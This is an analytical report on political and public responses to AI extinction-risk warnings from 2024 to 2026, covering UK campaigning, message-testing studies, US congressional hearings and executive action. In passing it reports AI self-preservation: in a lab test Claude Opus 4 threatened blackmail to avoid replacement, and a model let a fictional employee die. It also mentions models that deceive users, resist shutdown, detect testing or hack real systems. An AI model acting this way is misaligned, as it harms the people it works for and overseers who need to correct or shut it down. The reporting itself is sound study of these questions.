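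ControlAI did well for its size on a subject that few politicians knew. The Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, was faster, but it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Counted from September 2024, when García Martínez gave her first briefings, ControlAI's rate falls to about 75 a year. Two members of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI wrote the analysis, and they acknowledge the connection.

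The campaign has had less access to ministers, who control most legislation. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI was mostly approaching backbenchers, so the comparison measures access more than influence.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption or loss of life would be enough. Like California's legislators, Sobel and his co-sponsors expressed the probability in words and left others to interpret them.

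The campaign later moved from regulation to prohibition. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort to have superintelligence formally recognised as a security threat. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

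### The opposing frames

Critics of these campaigns disagree with one another about as much as the campaigners do. Some think the risk is small, while others think talking about it is harmful regardless of its size.

People who warn about AI risk are most often dismissed as "doomers". The word covers both people who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 99%, and it usually implies that their views come from temperament or group loyalty. *Big Bang, Low Bar* records that the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about self-selection and group loyalty, but the same concern applies to people who work for AI companies.

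Critics who address the argument directly have a stronger case. A writer in the online science magazine Undark called the risk low because there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that forms hostile intentions or escapes every attempt to contain it. The writer also suggested that company leaders warn about a hypothetical threat because this costs them less than fixing present harms. By contrast, García Martínez explains in her briefings to politicians that AI systems sometimes deceive their users or resist being shut down, although no engineer programmed them to. Such behaviour makes loss of control easier to imagine, but it is far from showing that a system could defeat every safeguard.

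Narayanan and Kapoor developed a broader alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. AI could therefore be "normal" in their sense and still be transformative. They would rather help society withstand accidents and attacks than limit who can build powerful models. They disagree with MIRI mainly over whether people will have time to notice and correct mistakes. Rapid gains in what AI can do don't settle this disagreement, because the essay is largely about how fast people put those abilities to use. A sudden disaster would count heavily against the essay's view.

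Those who stress the race with China can accept that AI is dangerous, but they argue that if one country stops, a less careful rival will build superintelligence first. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and that if the United States stopped, China would still have a 90% chance of building it. Stopping alone would reduce the risk only from 10% to 9%, and the United States would give up its lead. If both countries stopped, the risk would fall almost to zero. The race is therefore a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty, unless the treaty could not be enforced.

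Unlike most messages in this debate, the race argument depends heavily on the size of the probability. A government that puts the risk at 1% may think winning is worth the risk, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner dies along with everyone else. Political leaders rarely spell this out. In September 2026 President Donald Trump answered new warnings by saying the United States was "leading China in AI", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

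### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Critics of the 2023 warnings called talk of extinction a distraction from present harms. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total.

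The three experiments ran online between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Everyone then rated AI's dangers. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read about existential risk and the control group.

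| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

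Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% standard by chance, so the significance labels in the table use a stricter one.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the stricter standard and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

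The effects on fear of extinction were small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, and the effect was not significant in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale for the same question. The control group read nothing, so some of the change may have come from reading any bad news about AI.

These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about everyday harms. They are less informative about politics. Legislative committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space, so an extinction story could displace a story about biased hiring even if readers stayed equally concerned about both.

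### Arguments that raise or lower people's estimates

AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, tested individual arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants gave their p(doom), were shown one of eleven arguments, and then gave it again. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

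The first version listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't move, although many of those who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would have occurred only about once in 80 tries. The main round left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates while 15% lowered them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. A gap of that size between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all is weak.

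One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only explained that AI could contribute to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it did badly at raising their estimates of the risk. People's opinions of an argument were evidently a poor guide to whether it had changed their minds.

The answer format also mattered. People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons with ranges than when they gave a number, probably because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem acceptable. People who used a slider changed their answers more in both directions, perhaps because they couldn't find the same spot twice. A campaign that tests its messages with a slider could mistake these changes for persuasion.

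Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including dangerous tools and the speed of change, did best. Arguments about hostile new minds did less well, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants who saw that appeal were told that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. A reader commenting on the post suggested that someone who had guessed 24% may have taken the 5% as good news and lowered their estimate. If so, a number that campaigners quote to alarm the public can reassure people who had estimated a higher risk. With only about 45 people for each argument, the rankings could easily change in a larger test.

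ControlAI's success with an appeal to experts is consistent with this, because its statement to politicians gives no percentage and so can't lower anyone's estimate in this way. A politician may also value famous names more as protection against ridicule than as evidence. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, an analysis of the reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement, Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other great dangers might also provoke a backlash, because people either care more about those dangers or find the comparison far-fetched. It could not tell whether this had made anyone less worried about AI.

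A live event produced a larger change. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his book at Harvard University, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of about 180 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates.

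| How much people already knew | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means very little. The event had no control group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results.

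Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. Because estimates and support both rose during the same hour, nobody can tell whether the higher estimates caused the stronger support.

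### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues believe the extinction message has already failed to build a movement. They point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the warnings and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but people ranked AI itself well below war, climate change and unemployment.

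Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. Research on other subjects has established these tendencies, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown they affect how people think about AI.

In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Forcing a choice in this way prevents people from rating everything highly. Each message came up about 3,500 times in all, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall order:

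- Jobs came first and children second.
- Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well.
- Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can only rank messages against one another, so one would come last even if all 18 persuaded people. Nobody in the study signed a petition or contacted a representative. Wording also affects the results. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. Three messages may therefore be too few to judge a theme by.

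The message about jobs performed best, but it may not lead people to demand a law. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children's safety may be the better subject for a campaign, since its three messages performed the most consistently and it appeals to both parties.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that laws made for everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic ones. An outcry over chatbots and children might produce safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems. The weak point, as they recognise, is that the outcry might produce only age limits and parental controls. Even if the strategy worked, it would suit someone who wants safer development better than someone who wants a ban on superintelligence,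 because a parent can support chatbot audits without supporting a ban.

### From perceived risk to support for policy

In the largest recent experiment on AI policy, which does not mention extinction, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

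People chose safety-first proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The proposals' other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and not statistically significant in China. Highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. If legislators resemble this group, they may be more willing than their voters to accept risk.

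The preference for safety was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky, found its effects on society unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. In the dispute over probability estimates, sceptics often draw the opposite conclusion from unpredictability, arguing that governments should wait because nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign these beliefs at random, though, so general anxiety could explain both the beliefs and the preference for safety.

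Other surveys have the same limitation. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a slider from 0% to 100%, then asked whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or pause indefinitely. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used the answers of 1,099 Americans to examine how perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI or banning some kinds of it.

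No published experiment appears to have given separate groups different probabilities of the same AI catastrophe and compared the policies they supported. The closest thing to evidence is the reader's explanation of the AI Impacts result, which concerns a single figure that nobody varied on purpose.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Everyone would read the same description of a loss of control over AI by a fixed date. Four groups would each see a different probability (0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%), and a fifth would see none. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that each figure could be a real answer from one of them, so the experimenters would not have to invent figures or attribute them to different kinds of sources. All five groups would learn that experts disagree.

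Participants would then say how likely they thought the catastrophe was, since many would not simply accept the stated figure. They would also say which policies they supported and the most they would pay for each in higher prices or taxes. Their answers on payment would help show which theory fits best, since expected loss, probability weighting and probability neglect predict very different increases in that amount when the risk rises from 1% to 10%. A second version with a milder harm, such as an expensive accident that injures no one, would show whether people ignore the probability only when the outcome is terrifying.

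An experiment with five groups would need about 7,800 people, or 1,560 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Legislators would be much harder to study. If ControlAI had mentioned a probability in a randomly chosen half of 160 briefings, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more in the share of legislators who signed.

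## How US lawmakers spoke about advanced AI, January 2025 to August 2026

Nobody has tested how American legislators react to different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but many of them spoke about advanced AI in 2025 and 2026. Some feared that people would lose control of it, and more feared losing a race to China. At a House hearing in June 2025, four members raised loss of control and none asked how likely it was. The Trump administration began 2025 by playing down AI safety. In June 2026 it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market because it feared that people might misuse the models' hacking abilities.

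### The case for racing

Vice President JD Vance set the administration's tone at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, a line The Spectator put at the top of *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025).

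By making that comparison, Vance was predicting transformative AI, though not AI that does most people's jobs. He said AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who feared it would replace workers were missing the point. Earlier officials had set the danger aside as unlikely or distant, or had said that it made no difference to current policy. Vance set it aside on the grounds that holding back would damage the economy and the future of the American project itself. He said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters", and he didn't say how large he thought the danger was.

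In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already asked lawmakers to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before anyone else. The commission evidently considered AGI likely enough to justify spending a great deal of money on it.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios in early 2025 that he had advised his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to confirm it. People who want to act on extinction risk before the evidence is clear reason the same way. But when Axios asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He agreed that there were risks "along the way", but did not say whether whoever built AGI could control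 it.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that summer on why the United States must lead in AI. The witnesses were defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present, and 14 of them spoke.

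| Main concern | Members |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, among other subjects | Krishnamoorthi (D), Tokuda (D), Dunn (R), Moran (R) |
| The contest with China | Moolenaar (R), Torres (D), Hinson (R), Nunn (R) |
| Whether safety work or state laws would slow the country down | Johnson (R), LaHood (R) |
| International limits on dangerous uses | Moulton (D) |
| Jobs, testing standards or propaganda | Brown (D), Khanna (D), Carson (D) |

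Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army". He used a fictional example to make the danger vivid because no real one exists. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should go on sale until "we know it is safe", which puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Future of Life Institute does.

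He and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, also cited laboratory results. Anthropic had given its model Claude Opus 4 a role at a fictional company, along with emails showing that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the committee that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in real use. When Krishnamoorthi asked about another test, Clark confirmed that a model had let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced.

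Dunn came closest to asking about the odds. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked. Clark said Dunn should not be worried, because American companies do this kind of research and publish it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Published research is a reason to expect warning of a problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is unlikely or that anyone could fix it.

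Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether it was "possible" that a country could lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to contend with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worried about AI systems that do their own research and solve problems in ways people can't control. He asked where the red line was, mainly meaning a line that China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AI can build its own successors, and Moran agreed.

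Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, was the only member to ask how large a risk was, but he was asking "how substantial" was the risk that getting safety right would make America lose the race. Neither Clark nor Mahnken gave a figure. Clark saw no conflict between safety and competitiveness so far, and argued that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Mahnken thought too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

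The witnesses did not volunteer a probability of catastrophe either, though Clark said that Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall separated the commercial race with China from a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of lost control and of weapons use, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent.

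Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter issue from that week, praised the members for a grasp of the subject that would have been unthinkable months earlier. It conceded that this might be wishful thinking, since Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal a few days later. Two Democrats and two Republicans raised loss of control at the hearing, so interest in it crossed party lines, but 14 members of a committee devoted to China are a poor sample of Congress.

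### A bill to measure the likelihood

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including a model's code and training data. Those that refused could not release their models and would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated could release a model even if it did badly in the tests.

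Unlike SB 53, this bill would require the government to collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each system. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Officials would draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization, in case it "seems likely to arise". Hawley and Blumenthal did not say what probability would count as "likely".

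Their definitions would make the resulting figures hard to use. One kind of adverse incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case of an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot writing 300 words when its operator told it to write 200. The likelihood of such a scenario is close to 100% for every model, so the figure would not help estimate the risk of extinction. The definition of superintelligence, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers only AI that might escape human control and pose "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which excludes any superintelligent system that is safe.

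Even with narrower definitions, testing has limits. If evaluators run a model *n* times and see no incident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 incidents a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The evaluators would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that can detect when they are being tested.

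Even with these limits, the bill would give Congress evidence about specific dangerous behaviour, which Beall had asked for in June and which is more than any survey of experts can offer. But LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, records no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

### The roundtable of April 2026

Members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with company executives and academics on 16 April 2026. The news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), which the office of the California Democrat Dave Min republished, quotes many of the members by name. Many were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just announced and was limiting to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems.

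Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "in any way" that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Like Tokuda, he was asking whether the outcome was possible, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully have said yes.

Robert Atkinson, whose think tank had given its Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI ten years earlier, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research", because people need to know much more about how the models work.

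The other members raised concerns about sexual deepfakes, government data in chatbots, the climate, and military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on people's lives. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was delighted by an automated factory and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

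### Two attempts to survey the whole of Congress

Hearings record only the views of members who choose to speak. Two people have each tried to cover every member by collecting public statements. Their collections are harder to interpret than ControlAI's list of British politicians, who all signed the same text.

In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI*. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress, and OpenAI's GPT-4o score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China. Roe compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology. He estimated that repeating the exercise would cost about $300.

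Claude found no substantial statements by 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe listed 21 members, about 4%, who clearly took AGI seriously, and described what each feared.

| Members who took AGI seriously | Democrats | Republicans | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| At least somewhat concerned about safety | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Focused mainly or only on the race with China | 1 | 6 | 0 |

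Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to expect powerful AI but drew different conclusions. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". The table is a rough guide, because Roe qualified several of his descriptions with words such as "somewhat" and "maybe". Across Congress, he found that most members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, though the rest of the plot seemed to show no pattern.

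Roe also claimed that "those who know the technology fear it". Three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training: Lieu; Bill Foster, a physicist; and Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. These three examples can't establish the claim because Roe did not check how many technically trained members are unconcerned. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, is not on Roe's list.

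Roe admits that the scores are noisy. He checked the quotations he published and some of the others, and found a minor mistake in at least one, but nobody checked the whole collection. He scored Tokuda on the basis of very few statements. The China scale gives zero both to members who never mention the country and to those who think it irrelevant. A more basic problem, raised by a reader who works in politics, is that members can express concern about something and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The existential-risk score measures concern without separating how likely a member thinks a catastrophe is from how bad they think it would be.

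Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, used statements and proposed bills to classify about 255 members of Congress as generally positive, generally critical or mixed on AI. She then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She published the results in early June 2026.

Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15% of either group took the opposite view. Members of both parties confirmed the split. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of the earlier cooperation had "ground to a halt". In 2024, a House task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans agreed on 85 recommendations about AI.

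Mathur calls her method inherently subjective. After her emails drew anxious messages from Democratic offices, she moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". One was Min, whose warning at the April roundtable of a revolution had put him in the critical group. Without those changes, nearly 70% of the Democrats would have been rated critical, about the same as the share of Republicans rated positive. The changes may have biased her final figures, which partly measure how Democrats want to appear. Mathur suggests that campaign money from the AI industry may be one reason for their caution.

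Her categories are also a poor measure of views on transformative AI. A senator who wanted faster permits for data centres counted as positive, and one who feared for Americans' privacy counted as critical. Either might think superintelligence will kill everyone, or might never have considered it. Her result therefore doesn't contradict Roe's, since the parties can disagree about regulating AI while containing equal numbers of people who expect AGI. Neither survey reports any member's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and very few members seem ever to have given one.

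### The administration changes course

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It begins by condemning "overly burdensome regulation". It directs officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

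The order rules out requiring a licence to release a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

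Officials told Axios that they had first asked Anthropic to hold back the models, without success. They feared that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which they thought might take a few weeks.

At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing that no law authorizes. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but Transformer's writer, who thinks dangerous models probably need government oversight, reached much the same conclusion.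 The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but was still keeping it secret in October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal site Lawfare.

### Whether demonstrations moved officials

The timing suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's mind. Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" 14 months before the model was announced, and the president issued his order within two months of the announcement. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained the order by pointing to what models can already do, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them. Officials had known for years about experts' estimates of extinction risk without doing anything comparable, and the order contains no probability estimates.

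The administration may also have banned Anthropic's models out of hostility to the company. It had been fighting Anthropic since at least February over military use of its AI, and had tried to label the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Transformer's writer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes hostility alone a less likely motive, since officials had no such quarrel with OpenAI. Hostility to Anthropic also would not explain the order of 2 June, which applies to every developer.

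A demonstration also changes a probability estimate more than it replaces it. Mythos showed that someone could build an AI that can hack banks. An official who had ignored the danger because such a system seemed far off had good reason to reconsider, even if their view of how much damage it would do hadn't changed. No demonstration has yet shown that anyone can build superintelligence.

Not every demonstration led to action. Members of Congress discussed the blackmail experiment in June 2025, but the bill to test for such behaviour did not advance. The experiment concerned how a model might act in a fictional office. Mythos, by contrast, could threaten the government's own computers, which the National Security Agency and other bodies already existed to protect. In Kingdon's terms, hacking was already a problem with officials responsible for it, while loss of control was still a condition.

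The order reflects this difference. It does not mention loss of control or extinction, and its framework covers a model only if the model is skilled at cyberattacks. A model that deceived its developers and resisted being switched off would not qualify for testing unless it was also skilled at cyberattacks. Some members of Congress had begun to address wider dangers by August, when Conner described the newly introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to do so. By then, companies had disclosed several cases of their own models hacking into real systems.

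## The 10 percent warning and its aftermath, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. AI researchers had given similar odds in surveys for years without much effect on politics. This time dozens of members of Congress called for action, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, and President Donald Trump called the fear a hoax. Polls taken afterward found that the public was worried, but they provide little evidence that the warning made people more worried.

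### Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers who spoke carefully to the press were afraid in private.

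In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The sentence gives no probability, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might have agreed with it.

*Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after only four months, two months before he would have received them. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but his warning did not promote that company either.

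Axios called him a whistleblower, but he reported no specific wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pushing ahead. His contribution to the public debate was mostly testimony about what his colleagues believed, and any of them could have contradicted him.

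Several people in the field confirmed the concern behind the warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of the company's models, so Pentagon officials were not neutral judges of what Anthropic's researchers said.

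### What Hubinger wrote

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post by Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from existing models low.

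The "we" in the post covers only the belief that AI could kill everyone. The figure is Hubinger's own, and he gave no upper limit. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report, keeps the "more than" and the ten-year period, but other versions changed the period or added a condition.

Some accounts of the warning shortened its ten-year period. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses "within the decade" in its summary but "within the next decade" in the article. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a blog post by the programmer paddo, uses "this decade". If the decade ends in December 2030, that leaves a little over four years. At a constant annual risk, a 10% chance over ten years amounts to about 4% by then, so the shorter version more than doubles the implied annual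 risk. Coxon's own deadline was the end of the decade, which probably explains the confusion.

Maxwell's summary gives a 10% chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post does not contain. His estimate covers every way the next ten years might go, including those in which researchers find safeguards that work, so the added condition makes his warning sound milder than it was. For example, if he thought researchers had an even chance of finding such safeguards, and that the risk would then disappear, an overall 10% would mean a 20% chance of extinction without them.

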